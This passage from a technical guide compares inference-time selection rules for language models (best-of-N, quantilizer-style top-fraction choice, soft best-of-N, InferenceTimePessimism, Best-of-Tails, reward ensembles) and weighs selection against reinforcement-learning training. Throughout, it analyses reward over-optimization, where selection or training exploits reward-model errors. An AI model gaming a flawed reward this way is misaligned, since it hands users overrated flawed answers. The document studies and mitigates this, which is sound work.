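| N | Best-of-N: flawed answers | Proxy win rate | Top eighth: flawed answers | Proxy win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9% | 88.9% | 3.9% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 27.4% | 98.5% | 4.0% | 93.1% |
| 512 | 92.3% | 99.8% | 4.0% | 93.7% |

At N = 64, the top eighth contains eight answers, so a single flawed answer in the pool reaches the user one time in eight. Whatever N is, the rule makes no answer more than M times as likely as it was under the reference model, so flawed answers are limited to 8 × 0.5%, or 4%. The drawback is that the proxy win rate levels off at 1 − 1/(2M), or about 94%, instead of approaching 100%.

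Best-of-8 has the same cap of 8. Compared with it, drawing 64 candidates and choosing from the top eight adds about four points of proxy win rate but takes eight times the computation. For very large N, the returned answers have the same distribution as under rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that 1/M of answers pass.

The rule is closely related to the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016) as a safer design for AI systems that choose actions. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms the designer never thought to measure. With q = 1/M and the reference model as the base, this is the same cap. The protection depends on the base being fairly safe.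 If more than an eighth of the reference model's answers had the flaw, every answer chosen from the top eighth would have it too.

The rule can also beat best-of-N even when N is optimal. With the earlier reward model, which fails only in the top 1% of its ranking, best-of-N was correct at most 66% of the time. A random choice from the top half is correct 69% of the time whatever the pool size, because the top 1% makes up only a fiftieth of that half.

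When the scorer is accurate, choosing at random from the top-scoring candidates works worse than taking the best one. If 5% of programs pass a set of reliable tests, best-of-64 returns a passing program 96% of the time. A random choice from the top eighth does so only about 40% of the time, because on average most of those eight programs fail the tests.

Developers can choose M with the same stored pools they use to choose N. For each M, they average the true rewards of the top 1/M of each pool. Sriraman and Block's case for the rule is theoretical, and they report no experiments with language models.

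### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N gives every candidate some chance. It draws and scores N candidates as usual, then returns candidate i with probability

P(i) = exp(λ × r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(λ × r̂_j)

At λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely, which is the same as drawing one answer from the reference model. As λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-N. An equivalent method is to multiply each score by λ, add independent Gumbel noise, and select the candidate with the highest total.

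When the pool in the egg example includes the false answer "Three weeks", soft best-of-N with λ = 1 returns that answer 52% of the time instead of every time. It returns the detailed correct answer 32% of the time. But 4% of the time it returns either the remark about protein or the advice to trust the smell, which best-of-N would never choose from that pool.

As N grows, soft best-of-N converges to exponential tilting, the ideal trade-off between average reward and KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

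KL(tilted distribution ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ sinh²(λ/2) / N

and that no bound can shrink faster than 1/N in general. For large λ the bound is roughly e^λ/(4N), so raising λ by 1 takes 2.7 times as many candidates for the same accuracy. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 nats up to about λ = 3.3 with 64 candidates, and up to about λ = 6 with 1,024.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the distance from the reference model:

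KL(soft best-of-N ‖ π_ref) ≤ log[N / (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−λ))]

This never exceeds λ, however large N is. The expression in square brackets also caps how much likelier any answer can become. With λ = 3, no answer becomes more than about 20 times as likely, even with a million candidates.

These bounds require scores on a fixed scale. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, so the same λ can make selection cautious when a prompt's scores are close together and aggressive when they are widely spread. Aminian and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues both avoid this problem in their theory by converting scores to percentiles.

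Khalaf and colleagues show that, for a large pool, the best λ leaves zero covariance between true reward and proxy percentile among the returned answers. Raising λ shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, which helps only while those answers are better on average. Their HedgeTune algorithm can solve for λ in the same way as for N.

On the 60,000 summaries from the HedgeTune tests, with the proxy's errors confined to the top 5% of scores, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. With trained proxy reward models, best-of-N's true reward peaked and then fell as N grew, while soft best-of-N with a tuned λ stayed at that peak. A developer who stopped at the best N would therefore have gained little from softening, because its advantage was over best-of-N with too many candidates.

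Aminian and colleagues find that softer selection helps most when the proxy reward is poor. This fits the earlier test with a safety filter, where softer selection returned more unsafe answers than best-of-N when the reward model was good.

### A random number of candidates

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, keeps the highest-scoring candidate but makes N random. The system draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. The average number of candidates is μ + 1. An answer at score percentile u becomes more likely by a factor of

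(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

When rewards are percentiles, Best-of-Poisson is almost exactly equivalent to exponential tilting. If λ gives the two methods the same average reward, their KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson therefore comes very close to the ideal trade-off between reward and KL divergence, using a single parameter that can take any positive value.

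Best-of-Poisson offers no extra protection against reward errors. In the example, it returns a flawed answer 27% of the time with an average of 64 candidates and 92% of the time with an average of 512, just like best-of-N. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, its true reward also rose and then collapsed. Best-of-N was already close to the best win rate for its KL divergence, so Best-of-Poisson had little room to improve on it. Best-of-Poisson also uses only the order of the scores, so it shares best-of-N's weakness when one rare answer is far better than the others.

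### Limiting the harm from squared error

InferenceTimePessimism takes its name from a principle in reinforcement learning, which is to treat an uncertain estimate as if it might be too high. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed it for reward models that are accurate on average but may be wrong about rare answers. The developer sets a caution parameter, β, and the system does the following:

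1. Draw N candidates and score them on a scale from 0 to R_max.
2. Find the cutoff τ at which the average of max(r̂ − τ, 0) over the pool equals β.
3. Give each candidate a weight of max(r̂ − τ, 0)/β.
4. Go through the candidates in order and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by (R_max − τ)/β, the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted.
5. If the system accepts none, return one more draw from the reference model.

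The equation in step 2 is the one that set the threshold in the Pandora's Box problem, with β in place of the cost of a draw. The weight is the intended density ratio. For a pool with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the weights are:

| β | Cutoff τ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 1.89 |

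A small β acts like best-of-N, and a larger one spreads the choice over more candidates.

The weights solve an exact problem. They maximize average proxy reward minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference model, which is (C − 1)/2, where C is the average density ratio of the returned answers. C is useful because it limits the harm that reward errors can do. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the reference model's answers, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

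average error on returned answers ≤ √(C × ε²)

KL divergence gives no such guarantee. The earlier policy that exploited a one-in-a-million scoring mistake has a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, but its C is about 2, compared with 1 for the reference model.

For a fixed β, the theoretical guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. The required N grows roughly in proportion to R_max/β, whereas the number of candidates needed for rejection sampling from an exponentially tilted distribution can grow exponentially in that ratio.

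### The rules at the same cap

In the next table, each rule is set to make the highest-scoring answers eight times as likely as before, so each would return about 4% flawed answers in the example. The figures assume that scores are percentiles and, for rules whose strength does not depend on N, that the pool is very large.

| Rule | Setting | Proxy win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Average density ratio C |
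|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 8 | 87.5% | 1.08 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 7 | 87.8% | 1.10 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N | N = 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 4.3 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 1/32 | 91.7% | 1.58 | 5.3 |
| Random choice from the top eighth | M = 8 | 93.8% | 2.08 | 8.0 |

Choosing from the top fraction gives the highest proxy win rate for a given cap on the density ratio. InferenceTimePessimism does so for a given C, and exponential tilting does so for a given KL divergence. The best rule depends on the kind of reward error the developer is worried about. Capping the density ratio is right for rare errors of unknown size, while limiting C suits errors whose mean square is small.

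### Adapting the rule to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the right amount of caution varies between prompts and can be judged from the candidates' scores. The rule should strongly favor the highest-scoring candidates when very few score near the maximum, and be more cautious when many do. The paper calls the second case a heavy tail, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

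1. Draw N candidates, scale their scores to between 0 and 1, and sort them from the highest, r₍₁₎, to the lowest.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √N, and estimate κ = (1/K) × Σ_j log[(1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍j₎)], with j running from 1 to K.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median value of κ across prompts.
4. Give each candidate a weight of [1 + (α − 1) × λ × r̂]^(1/(α − 1)), and return one at random in proportion to the weights.

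Suppose N = 16 and κ₀ = 0.3. If the five highest scores are 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, κ is 0.13 and α is 1.3. If they are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, κ is 1.1 and α is 1.8. The weights approach those of soft best-of-N as α approaches 1. As α approaches 2, they approach 1 + λr̂, which favours high scores much less strongly.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models and four reward models. They also tested it on general requests from AlpacaFarm, with a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N peaked and then declined, while the pessimistic baseline levelled off early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached a higher true reward than the pessimistic baseline.

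The pessimistic baseline may have been weaker than Huang and colleagues' rule. *Best-of-Tails* writes that rule without the cutoff τ, which the exact solution for a χ² penalty needs. Without the cutoff, the weights can rise at most in direct proportion to the score. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rule then wins at most 67% of comparisons by the proxy reward, but with the cutoff it can approach 100%.

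The method also relies on an indirect signal, because the shape of the scores does not show whether the highest ones are correct. On an easy question, most candidates may be right and score near the maximum, and the method would still make selection more cautious. In the example where flawed answers appear 1 in 200 times, they would barely change κ in a pool of 64. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 candidates, that scores with several clusters can make it misleading, and that developers must tune κ₀ and K.

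### Correcting the scores before choosing

A reward model is more likely to be wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of such answers and then apply best-of-N as usual. They adapt a technique called Random Network Distillation, which encourages exploration in reinforcement learning. A network that has learned to make predictions on familiar inputs makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Curiosity-based training rewards an agent for finding novelty. The caution method trains an error model on typical answers and subtracts a penalty when its prediction error is high:

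adjusted score = r̂ − penalty weight × prediction error

Yu and colleagues report that the penalty substantially reduces reward hacking and takes little computation. They also prove that it improves on best-of-N in a simplified linear setting. Unlike rules based on scores alone, the penalty uses information about the answer itself. If the flawed 1 in 200 are odd-looking texts, it could remove them without discarding the ordinary answers that deserve high scores.

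A flawed answer that looks ordinary would get little or no penalty. For example, "Three weeks, as long as the shell is intact" reads like any other storage tip. An unusual but excellent answer could also lose to a routine one. Developers can check for both problems by comparing the penalties on good and bad high-scoring answers.

An older approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues rated each answer by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its average minus a penalty for disagreement. These ratings nearly eliminated over-optimization in their best-of-N experiments. Khalaf and colleagues later reused Coste and colleagues' data to test soft best-of-N.

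Ensembles work only if their members make different mistakes. Suppose each of four reward models misses a certain flaw 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all four miss it, making even the lowest score too high, only once in 10,000 times. If the mistakes come from a bias in shared training data, all four fail together and the rate stays at 10%. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found such shared errors and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Models that had different random seeds from pretraining onwards made a better ensemble than models that differed only in fine-tuning.

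Using models from different developers may not be enough either. All five open reward models in Fein and colleagues' 2026 tests scored a wrong answer higher when it sounded more confident, so an ensemble of the five would do the same. Scoring with an ensemble of four also takes four times as much computation as scoring with one model.

### Is plain best-of-N good enough?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can be suboptimal even with the best possible N, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results use different definitions of success and error.

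Both papers compare a selection rule with a target policy, such as one that returns only correct answers. Regret is how far the rule falls short of that policy. The bounds omit constant factors, so ≲ means "at most a constant times".

Huang and colleagues measure success by average true reward and the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error, ε². They measure coverage by C*, the target policy's average density ratio. If the reference model is correct 5% of the time and the target returns only its correct answers, C* is 20. A lower C* means better coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithms, the results are:

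| Rule | Regret in average true reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N, with N above about C* | ≲ C*/N + √(N × ε²) |
| Best-of-N with the best N | ≲ (C* × ε²)^(1/3) |
| InferenceTimePessimism with the best β | ≲ √(C* × ε²) |
| Any rule, in the hardest case | ≥ ¼ × √(C* × ε²) |

As N grows, C*/N in the best-of-N bound falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, while √(N × ε²) rises because selection is more likely to return an answer the reward model overrates. For example, if the reward model overrates 1% of answers by 0.1 and scores the rest correctly, ε is 0.01. If those overrated answers also outscore all others, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time.

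The bound for best-of-N with the best N is tight in its dependence on ε. Huang and colleagues construct cases with good coverage in which best-of-N has regret of about ε^(2/3) for every N. Ignoring constants, this is 0.046 when ε = 0.01, compared with 0.01 for InferenceTimePessimism. InferenceTimePessimism needs more candidates for its guarantee, on the order of 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3), or roughly 100 instead of 22.

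Best-of-N nearly matches the ideal when the target's highest density ratio, C∞, is not much larger than its average. Its regret is then at most about √(C∞ × ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example with 5% correct answers, every correct answer becomes 20 times as likely, so the highest and average ratios are equal. They differ when the target policy greatly favours a few rare answers. If 99.9% of its output has a density ratio of 2 and 0.1% has a ratio of 1,000, the average is about 3 and the highest is 1,000.

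Sriraman and Block measure success by the true win rate against the reference model. They measure the reward model's accuracy by ε_pw, roughly the share of pairs of reference answers that it ranks differently from the true reward. For coverage they use E_M, the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's. When the target returns only the correct 5%, E_10 is 50%, because a rule with a cap of 10 can return correct answers at most half the time. E_20 is zero. Their bounds are:

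| Rule | Regret in win rate |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | ≲ N × ε_pw × L + E_(N/L), where L = log(1/ε_pw) |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | ≲ M × ε_pw + E_M + 1/N |
| Any rule, in the hardest case | ≳ the lowest value of M × ε_pw + E_M over all M |

Setting N to about M × L brings best-of-N within a logarithmic factor of the bound that holds for any rule. Choosing from the top 1/M matches that bound as N grows, and increasing N does not weaken its guarantee. In the proof, the term M × ε_pw comes from the cap, because if no answer becomes more than M times as likely, ranking errors can occur at most M times as often.

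The results are compatible because average reward and win rate can rank policies differently. Suppose 1% of answers have a true reward of 1, and the rest range from 0 to 0.01. A policy that always returns an answer at the 95th percentile wins 95% of comparisons but has an average reward of about 0.01. A policy that returns one of the exceptional answers half the time and a median answer the other half wins only 75% of comparisons but has an average reward of about 0.5. Sriraman and Block explain that Huang and colleagues' hard cases depend on rare answers that greatly affect average reward but hardly affect win rate.

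The two measures of reward error, squared error and pairwise error, also differ. If a reward model gives every answer ten times its true reward, its squared error is large, but it ranks every pair correctly, so best-of-N still picks the best candidate. If many answers are almost equally good, tiny errors can scramble their order, which makes pairwise error large while squared error stays close to zero.

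Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the better measure, since developers train and evaluate reward models with comparisons and nobody observes the true reward as a number. This argument is persuasive for everyday quality but less so for safety, because win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one each as one lost comparison. If best-of-N returned a dangerous answer 1% of the time, those answers would lower its win rate by at most one percentage point. A developer worried about rare, serious harm needs a measure that reflects how bad each failure is.

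Neither theorem predicts how well a particular reward model will perform. Suppose a reward model misranks 10% of pairs, fewer than the 17% that OpenAI's summary reward model got wrong on edited summaries. Even with a constant factor of 1, the error term for best-of-N exceeds 100% at N = 5, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for pools of that size or larger. The bound has to cover the worst case, in which errors are concentrated at the top of the ranking. Real errors seldom are, so best-of-N often works well at much larger N.

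Sriraman and Block also prove that the win-rate regret of InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily many times that of a choice from the top 1/M, even when both use their best settings, though both regrets may be small. Their guarantees also cover comparisons with another model, such as GPT-4, if that model is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model to give any particular answer. The bounds then grow with that number, and the 1/N term for the top-fraction rule becomes √(M/N), which shrinks much more slowly as N grows.

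### Results with tuned and untuned N

Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers per prompt, and each method used up to 8,192 of them. InferenceTimePessimism used the best β for each combination of models and task, while best-of-N always used N = 8,192. When InferenceTimePessimism accepted no candidate, they returned the best-of-N winner instead of a fresh draw. The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single answer.

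| Task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| GSM8K | Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| MATH | Gemma-RM | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| MATH | Llama-RM | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| MATH | ArmoRM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, the new rule turned a clear loss into a gain. With ArmoRM, it lost part of the benefit, and on GSM8K the difference was much larger than the statistical error. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K prompt in detail and found that ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one. The top-scoring candidate in a large enough pool would therefore always be correct for that prompt, so caution has no benefit there.

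The comparison put best-of-N at a disadvantage because it fixed N, the method's only setting, at a value poorly suited to a weak reward model. When Huang and colleagues tuned N, the two methods performed similarly. Sriraman and Block, describing the same results, wrote that best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better or needed fewer candidates. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy almost never declined as N grew, with only small dips for some values of β, so its main practical benefit was protection against choosing too large an N.

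Huang and colleagues suspect that the tie comes from their tasks, where each answer is either right or wrong. The target's highest and average density ratios are then equal, and their theory predicts that a tuned best-of-N will do well in that case. A fairer test of the theory would use graded quality, such as the soundness of every step in a proof. They also tried general requests from AlpacaEval, but with 128 prompts and five repetitions the results were too noisy to separate the methods.

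On this evidence, a developer who can measure true reward and tune N has little reason to replace best-of-N. The other rules are more useful when true reward is too expensive to measure, or when the best N varies so much between prompts that no single value suits them all. If the main worry is a rare flaw, the top-fraction rule is the easiest to set. For example, if a flaw occurs in at most 0.1% of ordinary answers and the developer can tolerate it in 2% of returned answers, M can be 20. The proxy win rate then levels off at 97.5%, and drawing more candidates cannot raise the flaw's rate above 2%.

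## Deciding between selection at inference and training the model

A developer with a reward model can use it to choose among finished answers or to train the model that writes them, usually through reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), draws a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If all the answers in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

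Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from exponential tilting, under which an answer's reward equals (1/λ) × log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ((1/λ) × [log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))])

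Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model π until the formula predicts the choices people made. It needs only stored comparisons, so it takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but nothing scores the new kinds of answers the model may start giving during training.

### When training becomes cheaper

Training costs a lot once, while selection costs a little more on every query. Let T be the cost of training and s the cost of scoring an answer, both measured in generations. Best-of-N costs N × (1 + s) per query and a trained model costs 1, so selection becomes the dearer option after

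T / (N × (1 + s) − 1) queries

Suppose training takes as much compute as 2 million generations, and scoring a candidate takes a fifth as much as generating one. Best-of-16 then uses the compute of 19.2 generations per query, 18.2 more than the trained model, so the two approaches break even after about 110,000 queries.

| N | Break-even if training costs 2 million generations | If it costs 200,000 |
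|---|---|---|
| 4 | 526,000 queries | 52,600 |
| 16 | 110,000 | 11,000 |
| 64 | 26,400 | 2,640 |

A popular chatbot could pass 110,000 queries within a day. An internal tool with 200 queries a day would take 18 months to reach that number. By then, its developer may well have replaced the reward model and would have to pay for training again.

Small training runs can take much less compute than 2 million generations. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 reading questions with eight answers each, or about 160,000 generations. Even if the weight updates tripled the total compute, training would break even with best-of-16 at about 26,000 queries. A realistic estimate also includes failed runs. The paper's reported experiments took about 1,850 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 4,500.

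The formula applies only when both options give equally good answers, so N should be the pool size at which best-of-N matches the trained model. On general requests from the UltraFeedback data set, single answers from a GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.741 on average, the same as the reference model with best-of-50. Compared with best-of-50, a training run of 2 million generations saves compute overall after 34,000 queries. But the same reward model was used for training, selection and grading, so the two match in proxy reward, and people might not rate them equally.

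### Answers the reference model almost never gives

If the reference model produces a good answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-64 succeeds at most 0.64% of the time, because best-of-N can multiply the probability of a good answer by at most N. Training can go further because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced. Ten rounds that each double the probability of a good answer would raise it from 0.01% to about 10%.

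Reinforcement learning still has to sample a good answer before it can reward one. If the model succeeds on 0.1% of samples, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success. Training often works anyway because skills carry over from prompts where the model succeeds more often, whereas selecting among answers to one prompt doesn't improve the model's answers to other prompts.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' results show how much the choice between selection and training depends on the task. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on four tasks, then scored the best answer in pools of different sizes. Scores run from 0 to 1. They used the same score to pick the best answer and to grade it, so the table shows what selection achieves with an error-free scorer.

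| Task | Reference model, best of 3 | Reference model, best of 30 | GRPO, best of 3 | GRPO, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools (ToolRL) | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.921 | 0.925 |
| Multi-step reading questions (MuSiQue) | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.711 | 0.728 |
| Chains of masked names (EUREQA) | 0.081 | 0.153 | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| Mazes with items to collect | 0.341 | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.432 |

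On tool calls, nearly all of the reference model's attempts earned the same low score, so 27 extra candidates raised the score by about 0.01. Training fixed the problem, which no practical increase in N would have done. In the mazes, the reference model wrote many bad routes and a few excellent ones, and picking the best of 30 beat every trained model in the study. A route that reaches the exit, avoids lava and collects nothing scores 0.5, so GRPO's flat score of 0.432 suggests that the model learned a safe route to the exit and little else. Each figure comes from a single training run, which matters for the small differences in the EUREQA row but hardly matters for the mazes.

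Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, find a similar split in a theoretical analysis. They compare best-of-N with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict good answers token by token, on the simplified task of generating strings of bits. Fine-tuning works better for long answers if the model can represent the right behaviour exactly. If it can't, best-of-N may learn more from the same number of examples or work better for long answers, depending on how the model falls short.

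### What happens when the scorer is absent

Suppose the reference model complies with a certain harmful request 20% of the time, and the scorer always ranks refusals first. Best-of-16 complies only when all 16 candidates do, which is less than once in 100 billion requests. The rate is still 20% if the scoring server crashes and the system falls back to single answers, if someone copies the weights, or if another team in the company calls the model directly.

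Training changes the weights, so every copy of the trained model has the new behaviour. Training is therefore the natural choice for a developer who releases a model for download, though anyone who downloads it can train the behaviour away.

The same permanence is a drawback when training goes wrong. A side effect of training can appear on any prompt, including kinds that nobody tested, while selection affects only the queries it runs on. Developers can switch selection off in seconds or replace the reward model within hours. To undo training, they have to restore an older copy of the weights, and if the reward was wrong, they have to correct it and train again. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) say that fine-tuning can also degrade a model's knowledge.

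Selection is harder for agents because their outputs include actions. A system can score 16 draft emails before sending one, but it can't run 16 database commands and then keep the best unless each attempt runs in its own copy of the database. When the system can neither score actions before executing them nor try them in copies, the outcome depends on how the agent behaves without selection.

Errors in the reward model affect both approaches. Selection can make a bad answer at most N times as likely as it was under the original model, and a developer can inspect a record of every candidate and its score. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit on how much likelier a bad answer can become, although it reached a higher peak true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment. DPO is also prone to over-optimization.

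### Training a model to imitate its own best answers

Developers use distillation to try to get the behaviour of best-of-N from a model that generates only one answer per prompt. They run best-of-N on a set of training prompts, then train the model until its ordinary answers follow the best-of-N distribution.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) does this by minimizing the KL divergence from the trained model π to π_N. With the density ratio N × F^(N−1), and assuming no ties, that divergence is

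KL(π ‖ π_N) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − log N − (N − 1) × (average of log F)

Since log N is fixed, the training amounts to reinforcement learning with log F as the reward and a KL penalty:

maximize (N − 1) × (average of log F) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This reward penalizes bad answers much more than it favours excellent ones. At N = 16, it rises by 34.5 nats from the 1st percentile to the 10th, but by only 1.4 from the 90th to the 99th. Because the objective averages over the trained model's own answers, it heavily penalizes the model for giving answers that best-of-N would almost never return. It penalizes the model much less for omitting some that best-of-N would return, so the trained model's answers may be less varied than those of best-of-N. In tests on controlled generation and summarization, the method came closer to real best-of-N than the alternatives did, and it beat reinforcement learning with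 the usual KL-penalized reward.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, learns from the worst answer in each pool as well as the best. The gap between their log density ratios under best-of-N is (N − 1) × (log F_best − log F_worst), which averages

(N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For N = 8, this gap is about 18 nats. Training widens the gap between the two answers to that amount and no further, so there is no separate KL penalty to tune. This method produced the earlier model that imitated best-of-8 without giving much longer answers.

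Distillation can also be repeated. If a model copies best-of-N perfectly, taking the best of M of its answers gives exactly the best-of-(M × N) distribution of the original model. Four rounds with four candidates per prompt in each would therefore reach best-of-256. BOND, from Sessa and colleagues, also trains a single policy to reproduce best-of-N, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues group it with BoNBoN.

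The same arithmetic applies to errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a flaw occurs in 1 of 200 answers and always gets the top score. A model distilled to copy best-of-8 perfectly has the flaw in 3.9% of its answers. Applying best-of-16 to that model with the same reward model raises the rate to 47%, because the combination is equivalent to best-of-128. An N chosen for the original model is therefore too large for the distilled one, and the developer has to measure the best N again.

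A related test shows that imitation does little for problems the model can rarely solve. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) collected programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at most two of 64 attempts. They sampled solutions from the model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, which is distillation with a pass-or-fail scorer. For comparison, they had the model list several approaches to each problem and write one solution per approach. The table shows the share of similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks that each model solved.

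| Fine-tuning data | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions among 4 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions among 64 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 listed approaches | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect solutions from 4 listed approaches | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Drawing sixteen times as many ordinary samples helped much less than drawing four deliberately different ones. Wrong solutions with varied approaches were more useful than correct ones that used the model's usual approach. The ordinary samples mostly repeated strategies the model already tended to use, and training on the selected samples reinforced those strategies, so the scorer was not the main obstacle on problems this hard.

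### How training narrows the candidate pool

Training on human preferences makes a model's outputs more alike, as Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues documented in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Later work reviewed by Gurung and colleagues found the same trade-off when models were rewarded for correct answers. Reinforcement learning made a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, although prolonged training could partly extend what the model could solve.

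Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues counted the loss directly on the MuSiQue reading questions. For each question, the model must cite supporting paragraphs and give an answer, and it is scored separately on each part. The researchers treated two candidates as distinct if their sets of scores differed, and a candidate as competent if its total score was at least half the maximum.

| In a pool of 30 candidates | Reference model | After GRPO | After Vector Policy Optimization |
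|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct candidates | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Distinct and competent candidates | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |
| Average score of the best candidate | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.832 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the other 29 candidates usually added almost nothing. The GRPO-trained model still beat the reference model by a wide margin, because the reference model's answers varied mostly in how they failed. The number of distinct answers is therefore a poor guide to how well selection will work, and the number of distinct competent answers is a better one.

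Raising the temperature recovered little of the loss on MuSiQue. In separate runs, going from 0.7 to 1.5 increased GRPO's best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788, still well below the 0.847 that Vector Policy Optimization reached at its worst temperature. On EUREQA, a higher temperature closed more than half of the gap.

The narrowing seems to matter less when a preference reward model scores the candidates. On UltraFeedback, going from one candidate to 50 raised the reference model's score by 0.041 and the GRPO-trained model's by 0.038. Training alone also added about 0.04, and using both raised the score from 0.700 to 0.779. These scores are again the proxy reward, so part of the combined gain may be over-optimization.

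### Training a model for selection

Ordinary training optimizes for the best single answer, which can be the wrong goal if the system will draw several. Suppose approach A solves 60% of problems and approach B solves the other 40%. A model that gives one answer should always use A. With four candidates and a reliable checker, always using A still solves 60%, but a model that picks between A and B at random for each candidate solves 94%.

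The right reward for a model whose answers go through best-of-N depends on the selection step, because a candidate matters only if it outscores the rest of the pool. At the start of training, the value of raising the probability of an answer at percentile F therefore grows with F^N instead of F. Suppose one style of answer always lands at the 60th percentile, while another lands at the 99th half the time and at the 10th otherwise. The steady style has the higher average percentile, 60 against 54.5, but with N = 4 the erratic style has the higher value, 0.48 against 0.13.

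*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. It trains the model to maximize its win rate against the reference model when both use best-of-N, minus a KL penalty on the trained model. This can be done with ordinary reinforcement learning by changing the reward. The method first converts each score to a percentile among the reference model's answers, then transforms it to suit the procedure used at inference. Models trained this way won more often after selection than models trained on the raw reward.

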